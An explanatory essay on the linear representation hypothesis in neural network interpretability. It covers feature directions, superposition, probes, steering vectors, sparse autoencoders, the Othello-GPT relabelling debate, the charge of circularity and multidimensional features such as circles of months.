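# Features as directions in activation space: what the definition means and what it assumes

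## What does it mean to say that a feature is a direction?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and engineers don't choose what the intermediate numbers represent, so researchers have to work out afterwards what, if anything, those numbers mean.

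That work is called interpretability, and much of it rests on the idea that a property the network picks up from its input, such as "this text is in French" or "this review is favourable", corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. Researchers call the property a feature. The general claim that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, which in its strong form covers all features and in its weak form only some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by 2022, the earliest of them about human and animal cognition, and 612 by December 2025.

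### Vectors, directions, lines and rays

When a language model processes the text "The film was wonderful.", it first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it then computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. We can picture this vector as a point in a space with one axis per number. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper and three locate a point in a room, and the algebra is the same for longer lists. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small language models and tens of thousands in large ones.

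Those figures are for the residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer starts with a vector that depends on the token alone. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the residual stream at any depth is the starting vector plus every update so far. Most treatments leave the rescaling step before each layer out of this formula. Layers communicate only through this sum, so one layer passes information to a later one by adding a vector that the later layer can pick out.

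Picking out uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The dot product of (3, 1) and (2, 5) is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. When one vector has length 1, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it, with a minus sign if it points the opposite way. Vectors at right angles, called orthogonal vectors, have a dot product of zero.

The vector (3, 4) has length 5. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 with the same orientation. This is the direction of (3, 4), and (6, 8) and (30, 40) share it. The line through that direction contains all its multiples, including negative ones such as (−3, −4). The ray is the half of the line that starts at the origin and runs through (3, 4). The difference between a line and a ray matters when someone claims that sentiment is a direction. A line could represent hostile reviews on its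 negative side and warm ones on its positive side, whereas a ray could represent only degrees of warmth, from zero up, and hostility would need a separate ray.

Papers often use the word "direction" more loosely than this. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an early statement of the idea, defines a direction as any vector in a layer's space, including its length. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses unit vectors, and from here on "direction" means a unit vector.

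### From neurons to directions

Not every axis has a single meaning, though it is natural to guess that each one does. Researchers usually call an axis a neuron if the network applies a nonlinear function to it individually. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, Olah and colleagues found neurons that fire for curved edges at one particular orientation and for little else. But they also found a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They ruled out a hidden common factor by generating images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, which showed recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

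A neuron of this sort is polysemantic, and language models have many of them. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. The problem also showed up when GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

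A case in InceptionV1 suggests that features missing from individual neurons can be spread across several. A middle layer has a clean car detector. The next layer has none, and carries the car signal in several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The information is still there, but recovering it requires a weighted combination of neurons, which is a direction in activation space.

There is even less reason to focus on a single axis in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every layer's weights to match, and the model's outputs would stay the same even though every individual number had changed. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Anything meaningful there has to be preserved under the rotation, and a direction is preserved because it rotates with everything else.

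Research on word vectors had separately led to the idea that directions can represent concepts. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the vectors that a language model had learned for individual words. They subtracted the vector for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and got a vector very close to the one for "queen". They explained this by proposing that a relation such as male to female corresponds to a roughly constant difference between vectors, so adding about the same vector takes you from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". The direction of that vector is then a candidate for how the network represents gender.

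The example is famous partly because it works well. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy puzzles of this kind when it came out, but under 30% on a larger and more varied set a couple of years later. Some relations have a constant step, but it would be a mistake to assume that the rest do.

### The 2022 definition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the idea down as a formula, and most later work starts from it. In their definition a representation is linear if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and if, when features are active with values a₁, a₂ and so on, the activation vector is

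x = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …

The value measures how strongly the feature is present, so an absent feature has value zero and adds nothing to the vector. "Linear" describes only how the values combine to form the vector. A network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to detect that a sentence is sarcastic, but the definition concerns how the network stores the result.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature, without claiming to settle the question. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because "cat plus car" would then qualify just as "cat" does. Restricting features to properties that people understand is too narrow, because a network that predicts protein shapes may rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has named. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though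 they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition also treats two separate claims as one, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale.

The main reason to expect networks to store features as directions is that the next layer can read them easily. A neuron in that layer begins by taking the dot product of its weights with x, so it can pick up a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. A feature stored nonlinearly would need extra layers to extract. Training tends to find solutions that need less computation, which favors directions but doesn't prove that networks use them. Elhage and colleagues accept that one can build networks that store and retrieve information nonlinearly.

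### Two features in two dimensions

A small example shows both how the formula works and where it starts to cause trouble. Let W₁ = (1, 0) be the direction for "in French" and W₂ = (0.6, 0.8) the direction for "favourable". Both have length 1. A text that is French with value 2 and favourable with value 1 gets the activation vector

x = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

We can estimate the values from x by taking its dot product with each direction. For French this gives 2.6, but the true value is 2. For favourable it gives 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, but the true value is 1. The readings are too high because the directions overlap. The dot product of W₁ and W₂ is 0.6, so each reading includes 0.6 times the other feature's value, which adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to the reading for French and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the reading for favourable. This effect is usually called interference. If the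 directions were orthogonal, both readings would be exact.

Here the damage is easy to undo. Anyone who knows both directions has two equations, a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 2.6 and 0.6a₁ + a₂ = 2.2, and can solve them for 2 and 1. That remedy fails once there are more features than dimensions, a condition known as superposition. (The formal test concerns the table of dot products between all pairs of feature directions. In superposition that table has no inverse; in the example it has one.)

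*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the failure with colours. Red, green and blue are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next, with red at (1, 0). A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, is at (1/3, 0). So is a salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because the green and blue together cancel two thirds of the red. Since the two colours share the same point, no method of reading can tell them apart. If at most two of the three primaries are ever present together, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture, but this restriction excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

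The assumption that few features are active at once is called sparsity. It is plausible for language, since hardly any sentence involves both Korean text and web-server requests. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. A space with thousands of dimensions could therefore hold an enormous number of features, each interfering only slightly with the others.

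A network can also filter out small leaks. If only French is active, with value 1, the two directions from before give readings of 1 and 0.6, and the second is spurious. Subtracting 0.6 from both and replacing any negative result with zero, as a common type of artificial neuron does, gives 0.4 and 0. The strength is wrong, but the filter has correctly identified which feature is active. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that with n well-spread directions in d dimensions, this method correctly identifies any set of active features smaller than roughly the square root of d. They also proved that if the active features are chosen at random, it almost always succeeds up to a number on the order of d divided by the logarithm of n.

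Small networks can learn superposition through training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

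Whether large language models also use superposition is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis. Finding polysemantic neurons does not settle the question, because they can arise for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction penalty is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

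### How researchers find a direction

In a real network nobody knows W₁ and W₂ in advance. Researchers estimate them, and the usual tools start from different evidence.

A linear probe is fitted to labelled examples. To find a direction for sentiment, researchers collect activation vectors x from texts whose sentiment is already known and fit a vector of weights w so that the dot product of w and x, plus a constant, is high for favourable texts and low for hostile ones. The direction of w is then taken as the direction for sentiment. Researchers have fitted successful probes for many properties, including the sentiment of film reviews, the truth of statements, and the latitude and longitude of places. A successful probe shows that a linear function can recover the property from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

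Steering addresses that question by intervention. Researchers add a vector, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model is running and check whether the output changes in the expected way, for instance from gloomy to cheerful. The simplest steering vector is the mean difference, which is the average activation vector over inputs with the concept minus the average over inputs without it. This should work under the 2022 formula because, if the two sets of inputs differ only in the concept, every other term has the same average in both and cancels, which leaves a multiple of Wᵢ. Real sets of texts rarely differ in only one respect, so in practice the mean difference also includes some of the other differences.

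A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and no concept chosen beforehand. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a constant vector plus a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many entries at once. Each entry has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. To calculate how active an entry is, the autoencoder takes the dot product of the encoder direction with the (shifted) activation vector, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. To rebuild the activation vector, it multiplies each entry's decoder direction by that result and adds the products to the constant vector. Bricken and colleagues treat the decoder direction as the direction of the feature. They applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, training dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on eight billion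 activation vectors, and then examined the texts on which individual entries became active. Researchers later used the same approach to find an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased that entry's activation, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

These tools can return different vectors for the same concept. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) lists several studies in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was a poor choice for steering it.

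The formula doesn't specify where zero lies in a trained network, or whether −W₁ means anything. It also doesn't specify whether a text with value 2 is twice as French as a text with value 1, or whether the number measures something else, such as the model's confidence. If a probe and a dictionary give different directions, the formula doesn't determine which one is the feature. And if every tool for finding features can return only directions, it is unclear what result would show that some feature is not a direction.

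## Does the definition assume the hypothesis it is used to test?

The sentence "features are directions" can be read as a definition or as an empirical claim. If "feature" is just researchers' name for a direction in activation space, the sentence is true by definition and no experiment could test it. If "feature" means a property of the input, such as the favourable tone of a review, or a variable that the network computes and later uses, the sentence is a claim about how the network stores that information, and it could be false. The network might store the review's tone along a direction or in some other form, and finding out would require an experiment.

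The charge of circularity is that researchers use "feature" to mean a direction when they gather evidence and a property when they state their conclusion. Suppose someone trains a sparse autoencoder, calls every entry in its dictionary a feature, and reports that the network's features are directions. They would get the same result for any network, because a sparse autoencoder can only return directions.

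### How the meaning shifts

The shift can happen within a page. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the hypothesis as the claim that networks encode features as directions, then states that "a feature is a direction" whose interpretation comes from training. Encoding a feature as a direction does not make the feature itself a direction. A vinyl record encodes a song as a groove, but the song is not a groove, and a tape can hold the same song without one.

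The definition that Elhage and colleagues preferred in 2022, which ties features to the neurons of a sufficiently large network, has a milder version of the problem. Each neuron is an axis, and therefore a direction, so the definition excludes any property that no network stores along a single axis. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, points out that the definition makes sense only to someone who already accepts that a large enough network would give each feature its own direction. Part of the hypothesis can still be tested, since a real network is smaller than the imagined one and might store the same properties differently, but the definition excludes potential counterexamples from the start.

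This affects conclusions such as how many features a model is thought to have. Olah observed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a sparse autoencoder with 13 million entries had found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, and inferred that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the autoencoder had found. Smith replies that this inference holds only if a model must devote a direction to each thing it knows. Smith's alternative, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is tacit representation. For example, a chess player may move knights correctly through a collection of habits and heuristics, with no single item in their head that stands for the rule. If networks know some things this way,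 the claim that "all features are directions" is false if tacit knowledge counts as a feature, and merely incomplete if it doesn't.

### The strong and weak forms

Smith separated two versions of the hypothesis that earlier writers had conflated. The weak form holds that networks represent "some or many" features as directions, and the strong form holds that they represent "all (or the vast majority of)" features that way. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and warned that many successes for the weak form do little to establish the strong one, since people who look for directions will tend to find examples of them.

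When Lee and colleagues restated the two forms in 2026, they dropped the hedges and wrote "some" and "all". A single counterexample refutes "all", and they list several, including recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers and language models that arrange the weekdays in a circle. A few counterexamples are not enough to refute "the vast majority", because that would require counting features, and nobody can count features without first deciding what one feature is.

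*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The paper's version requires every feature to be a "linear, universal, scalable, disentangled" direction. Most of these adjectives add requirements to the plain claim that features lie along directions, so that claim could be true even if the strong form is false.

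Lee and colleagues make the opposite complaint about the weak form, that no evidence could refute it. Whenever someone finds a feature stored nonlinearly, a defender can answer, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" The weak form doesn't need this defence, because "some features are directions" stays true however many exceptions appear. Redefining the feature is more useful for defending the strong form. A defender can say that the network's real feature is something other than the property the experimenter had in mind, and that this other feature does lie along a direction. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that one can view even deliberately nonlinear constructions as linear ones "with more exotic features".

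The weak form justifies few general conclusions. Evidence about one feature doesn't carry over to another, even when the two share a name. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which one study tests by turning "king" into "queen" and another by looking for bias in sentences about nurses. Evidence about one model doesn't carry over to its successor either, and the models under study keep changing.

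### A claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset

Lee and colleagues propose dropping the general question of whether the hypothesis is true. Under their definition, anyone who claims that a feature is linearly represented must name a model, a location in it (usually a layer), and a distribution of inputs. They must also specify the feature by giving the set of values it can take, a rule that assigns the correct value to each input, a loss that scores wrong answers, and a tolerance ε for the average loss. Lee and colleagues then distinguish two claims.

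The claim about formation is that the network has built a linear representation of the feature. It is true if there are weights W and a constant b such that

average of loss(Wx + b, y) ≤ ε,

where x is the activation vector for an input, y is the correct value, and the average runs over the whole distribution of inputs. The claim about use is that the network relies on this representation to produce its output. To test it, researchers specify an intervention that changes the representation, and check whether the output changes as it would if the feature had really been different.

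For example, the feature might be sentiment at layer 12 of some model, with film reviews as inputs. The values are "favourable" and "hostile", the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the tolerance is 0.05. The formation claim is true if some linear classifier classifies at least 95% of such reviews correctly. The use claim is true if shifting the activations from hostile to favourable makes the model continue the text as it would continue a favourable review. Results for tweets, or for layer 20, would test a separate claim.

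Keeping the claims separate prevents researchers from mistaking a successful probe for evidence about what the model does. The definition also allows the hypothesis to fail, which is its main purpose. But it lets the researcher choose both the tolerance and the feature. Because y may be a list of several numbers, a researcher could label each weekday by its two coordinates on a circle and count the circle as linearly represented, though no single direction represents it.

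A larger problem is that a collection of local claims is not a theory of how networks store information. Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why a feature has a linear representation for some combinations of model, layer and dataset but not others. One possible explanation is frequency in the training data. Researchers have found linear relations between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in text, but not between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often. A hypothesis that predicted when a feature would have a linear representation would be more informative than either the strong or the weak form.

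### The Othello network

The best-known dispute over what counts as the feature concerns a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played in each game, not the rules or the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

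Li and colleagues tested whether the network keeps track of the board by training probes to read from the activation vector whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, only five to seven percentage points lower than linear probes on an untrained network with random weights. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got down to 1.7%, against about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on that board. They had found a variable that the network computed and used but that linear probes could not recover, which looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

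Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network with different labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and tested each probe on 1,000 games it had not seen. The table gives the share of squares that each type of probe classified correctly.

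| Type of probe | First layer measured | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear probe for black and white had learned almost nothing about colour, despite scoring 75%. Averaged over a whole game, a little under half the squares are empty, and whether a square has been played on is easy to read linearly. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 74%.

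A linear classifier cannot work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, even when each of these lies along its own axis. Let m = 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t = 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal, and white when they differ. On a plane with m and t as its axes, the black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear classifier would need a weight vector w and a constant b that make w·p + b positive at both black points and negative at both white points. Adding the two black conditions cancels w and leaves 2b > 0, but adding the two white conditions leaves 2b < 0, which is a contradiction. A nonlinear probe can read m and t separately and combine them, but it is then doing part of the computation that its success seems to reveal in the network.

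To test whether the model uses the probe's directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to the residual stream at each layer, shifting the representation of a disc from "yours" to "mine". They counted how many of the predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. Without intervention, the average was 2.72 errors per position. Adding the direction reduced it to 0.10, slightly lower than the 0.12 they report for editing through the nonlinear probe. Shifting a square's representation towards "empty" reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

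From around the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can decode the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end. Interventions on the board representation still work at these stages, so the representation matters, but the network seems to have a second way to find legal moves that doesn't need the full board.

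### Discovery or rescue?

A sceptic could say that the hypothesis failed its test. It implied that a linear probe should recover the board, and the probe did not. Researchers then replaced "black or white" with "mine or yours" and declared the hypothesis confirmed. If researchers can always redefine the feature after a failed test, no result could ever count against the hypothesis.

A redefinition is a discovery if it could have failed and if it explains more than the case that prompted it. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) describes what some researchers expected before the result was known. Olah had predicted on record that the nonlinear probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, an author of both Othello papers, expected a nonlinear one. Nanda leaned towards a linear representation but considered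 the successful interventions by Li and colleagues moderate evidence against it. The hypothesis had therefore led to a risky prediction, and informed people disagreed about it.

The new label also came from studying the network, rather than from trying one labelling after another until a probe succeeded. Nanda was examining individual neurons when he noticed one that responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed.

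The evidence for the mine-or-yours label goes beyond the probe's accuracy. A probe trained only on odd-numbered moves worked reasonably well on even-numbered ones once Nanda flipped its output. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Another study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), supports the same relabelling from the rules of the game, since deciding whether a move is legal requires knowing whose disc is whose but not the discs' colours. It reports 99.5% accuracy, but found that linear probes also succeed on a network with a single layer. Much of the mine-or-yours labelling may therefore be easy to obtain without tracking every flip, so the rise in accuracy from 91% to over 99% across the layers is better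 evidence than the final figure alone that the network computes the board.

Together, these points make the Othello relabelling a discovery rather than a rescue. Someone could have rescued the hypothesis by defining the feature as "whatever the nonlinear probe outputs" and observing that the output is a number along an axis, but that definition would have yielded no predictions.

Other cases are harder to settle. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". The distinction between formation and use leaves less room for choice.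 If later layers calculate the force directly from that neuron, squared distance is the variable the network uses. If some later layers use the distance and others use its square, calling either one *the* feature is a convention.

### Two ways to succeed trivially

Even when researchers agree on what the feature is, a claim that it is represented linearly can hold for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Every activation vector is a sum of the kind the 2022 formula describes. For example, (2.6, 0.8) is 2.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1). If the neurons count as the features, the formula therefore holds for every network, including an untrained one.

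*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) excludes this by adding three conditions. Only a few features may be active for any input, their values may not be negative, and the directions must be spread out enough that the values can be recovered from the activation vector. The neuron axes usually fail the first two conditions because a typical vector in the residual stream has thousands of non-zero entries, some of them negative. The conditions also help against the opposite trick, which Smith credits to Leo Gao, of giving every input its own dictionary entry. Similar texts would then have nearly parallel directions, which the third condition forbids.

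With these conditions, the hypothesis has consequences that could be false. For example, the most common features should appear in small dictionaries and persist in larger ones. Earlier studies had suggested that entries are unstable and split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of many sizes on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger size up to 131,072. This is evidence of stable structure, though it leaves open whether there is one correct dictionary. It also doesn't show that all the structure consists of directions, because sparse autoencoders can only return directions.

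Linear probes can also succeed trivially when they are fitted to too few points. If three points on a sheet of paper don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate those labelled A from those labelled B, whatever the labelling. With four points this can fail, as in the four Othello cases above. In d dimensions, separation is guaranteed for any d + 1 points in general position, meaning that they don't all fit into a flat space of fewer dimensions. This is because a linear probe has d weights and one constant, so fitting d + 1 labels exactly means solving d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. The Othello network has 512 dimensions, so a probe can perfectly separate any 513 activation vectors in general position, even if the labels are chosen by coin toss. For a model with 4,096 dimensions the number is 4,097, which is larger than many datasets of labelled sentences.

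The basic remedy is to test the probe on held-out data, because a probe that has only fitted labels assigned by coin toss will do no better than chance on examples it has not seen. This is why the formation claim of Lee and colleagues averages over the distribution of inputs rather than over the training examples, and why it matters that Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 new games.

Testing on held-out data doesn't always reveal memorisation, though, because new examples often repeat material from the training data. Suppose researchers assign every word a random part of speech, so that "bridge" always counts as a verb and "run" always counts as an adjective. A probe can memorise these assignments during training and apply them correctly to new sentences that contain the same words. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed such control tasks in 2019, along with a measure called selectivity,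 the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A probe that scored 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on invented ones would have a selectivity of only five points, and most of its success would reflect its capacity to memorise. A related check is to probe an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did, which shows how much a probe can recover from the raw input when the network has learned nothing.

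These controls all concern formation, so a claim about use still needs an intervention.

### Can a working definition change as research goes on?

Defenders of the hypothesis answer the charge of circularity by arguing that sciences rarely begin with correct definitions. Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 against committing too early to any definition of a feature, and Olah wrote in 2024 that definitions "can and should change and be fluid in research". Both cite *Proofs and Refutations*, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos.

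That book supports only part of the reply. In it, a class discusses a theorem about polyhedra, and some pupils respond to each counterexample by narrowing the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and prefers revisions that use the counterexample to find the faulty step in the proof. So it matters what kind of revision interpretability researchers have made.

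Olah's own revision of the definition was better than monster-barring because it let the troublesome cases in instead of excluding them. After other researchers reported features that seemed to need more than one dimension, Olah dropped the requirement that a feature be one-dimensional and kept the requirement that features add together and scale with intensity. Olah also said that if representations don't add and scale, the revised version fails too and "it's back to the drawing board".

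Olah argued that the Othello results support the revised definition as well as the old one, because probing for a property and adding a vector both test whether representations add and scale. That seems right, but then those results never tested the claim Olah gave up, that features are one-dimensional. Anyone who had cited them as evidence for that claim was taking it from the definition.

The hypothesis is still being revised, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports no consensus on how to formulate it. The paper shows that circles like the one formed by the months can arise when a network compresses one-dimensional features, so the cases that prompted Olah's revision may not have required it. It also identifies a possible exception to the revised version. If a network stores the cosine of an angle as a position along a direction, doubling that number produces a different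 cosine, or an impossible one, rather than a stronger version of the same feature.

The reply therefore succeeds for researchers who state, with each new definition, what would count against it, but not for those who take the hypothesis as permission to use linear tools. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists nearly forty papers that rely on the hypothesis to justify a method such as a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder, and six that report counterexamples. Findings from the first group can still accurately describe the models studied, but a study that searches only for directions cannot show that a nonlinear method would have found nothing better.

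## Does a linear feature have to be one-dimensional?

December is as close to January as it is to November, so a circle suits the months of the year better than positions along one direction. If "linear" means "one-dimensional", a network that arranges the months in a circle doesn't represent them linearly. The representation can still be linear under Olah's revised definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, because its two conditions, composition as addition and intensity as scaling, don't limit how many dimensions a feature may occupy. Elhage and colleagues promised an appendix on multidimensional features in 2022, but Olah acknowledged that they never published it.

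### Adding and scaling

Composition as addition means that the features' vectors add, as in the 2022 formula. If "in French" contributes (2, 0, 0) and "favourable" contributes (0, 1, 0), a favourable French text has the vector (2, 1, 0). A network would break this condition if it represented the combination with an unrelated vector, such as (0, 0, 5).

Intensity as scaling means that when a feature is more strongly present, its vector gets longer but keeps the same direction. If a mildly favourable review contributes (0, 1, 0), a review three times as favourable contributes (0, 3, 0). A network would violate this condition if it stored strength as an angle, with mild praise at (0, 1, 0) and strong praise at (0, 0, 1).

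In the 2022 formula each feature has one fixed direction. Olah's conditions allow the direction to depend on the feature's value, so that the activation vector becomes

x = a₁v₁(θ₁) + a₂v₂(θ₂) + …

where a is the intensity of a feature, θ is its value (which month, for instance), and v(θ) is the vector for that value. A one-dimensional feature is the special case in which v never changes.

### A cone of rays

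Suppose that at intensity 1 the months lie on a circle, with January at (1, 0, 1), April at (0, 1, 1), July at (−1, 0, 1), October at (0, −1, 1), and the others at equal steps in between. The first two coordinates give the position on the circle, and the third is the same for every month. By the scaling condition, January at intensity 2 is (2, 0, 2) and at intensity 0.5 is (0.5, 0, 0.5). All the intensities of January therefore form a ray, and each of the other months has a ray too. The rays meet at the origin, where the intensity is zero and the months no longer differ. Together they outline a cone with its tip at the origin. (Olah allows a constant vector to shift the tip elsewhere.)

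Moving along a ray changes only the intensity, so changing the month requires changing the angle. In this example, January is 21 degrees from February, 60 degrees from April and 90 degrees from July.

Under the scaling condition, two values of a feature can't lie on the same ray from the origin. If a network put the number five at (5, 0) and ten at (10, 0), the second vector would represent both ten and a five at twice the intensity. A number line therefore fails the condition, unless the number itself counts as the intensity. A flat spiral around the origin also fails, because a single ray crosses several of its turns. The addition condition constrains how a feature relates to other features. According to Olah, it is enough for the feature's subspace to be orthogonal, or almost orthogonal, to the others, though this isn't strictly necessary.

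Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found shapes of this kind in GPT-2. They grouped sparse autoencoder entries with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. One group produced the weekdays in order around a circle, another the months, and another the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared on the axes where the points varied second and third most. The axis of greatest variation corresponded to intensity, which also set the circle's radius, so the researchers suggested thinking of the overall shape as a cone.

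That matches Olah's description, but the method itself makes a cone likely. An autoencoder builds each point from non-negative multiples of decoder directions, so scaling down all the entries in a group together moves the point straight towards a common zero. The order of the weekdays is better evidence because the method doesn't impose it. Engels and colleagues call these features linear in the sense that they fit into a small linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

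Olah describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. Probing still works on such a feature, because a researcher who probes for January alone is looking for a single ray. *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features* makes the same point with a disc of colours, on which a probe can detect one shade of orange. But no ray is more basic than its neighbours, so the probe's direction reflects the value the researcher asked about. Researchers need further tests to decide whether the months form one feature or twelve separate ones.

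### Why linearity matters more than dimension

Olah considers addition and scaling more fundamental to linear features than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but if features did not add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider even basic matters such as how to interpret a network's weights.

The arithmetic of a single neuron shows why. A neuron with weights w computes w·x. If x is the sum of a vector u for French and a vector v for the month, then

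w·x = w·u + w·v,

and a researcher can work out separately what French and the month each contribute to the neuron's input. It makes no difference that v comes from a cone. Each month still contributes a definite amount, which doubles when the intensity doubles. Without addition, the neuron's response to a combination could be unrelated to its responses to the parts. A thousand features that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to study one by one.

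Olah also considered a third condition, that features be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. This follows from the other two conditions for one-dimensional features with well-separated directions, but it may not for a cone, because neighbouring values have nearly parallel directions.

In the month example, the third coordinate gives the intensity of the month feature exactly, whichever month it is. Detecting one particular month with a linear function is much harder. A linear function meant to return 1 for January and 0 for the other eleven months, all at intensity 1, will be off by at least about 0.47 for at least one month. That is barely better than always answering 0.5, which is off by 0.5. The function can only rise and fall smoothly around the circle, so a high value for January also means a high value for February.

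A linear function can still separate January from the other months. Ten times the first coordinate minus nine times the third gives 1 for January, −0.34 for February and December, and −19 for July, so only January is positive. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes a weak linear representation, which only requires that a flat boundary separate the inputs with the feature from those without it, from an ε-linear representation, which requires a linear function whose error stays below ε on every input. ε-linear features compose, so later layers can compute with them, but features that are only separable do not always compose.

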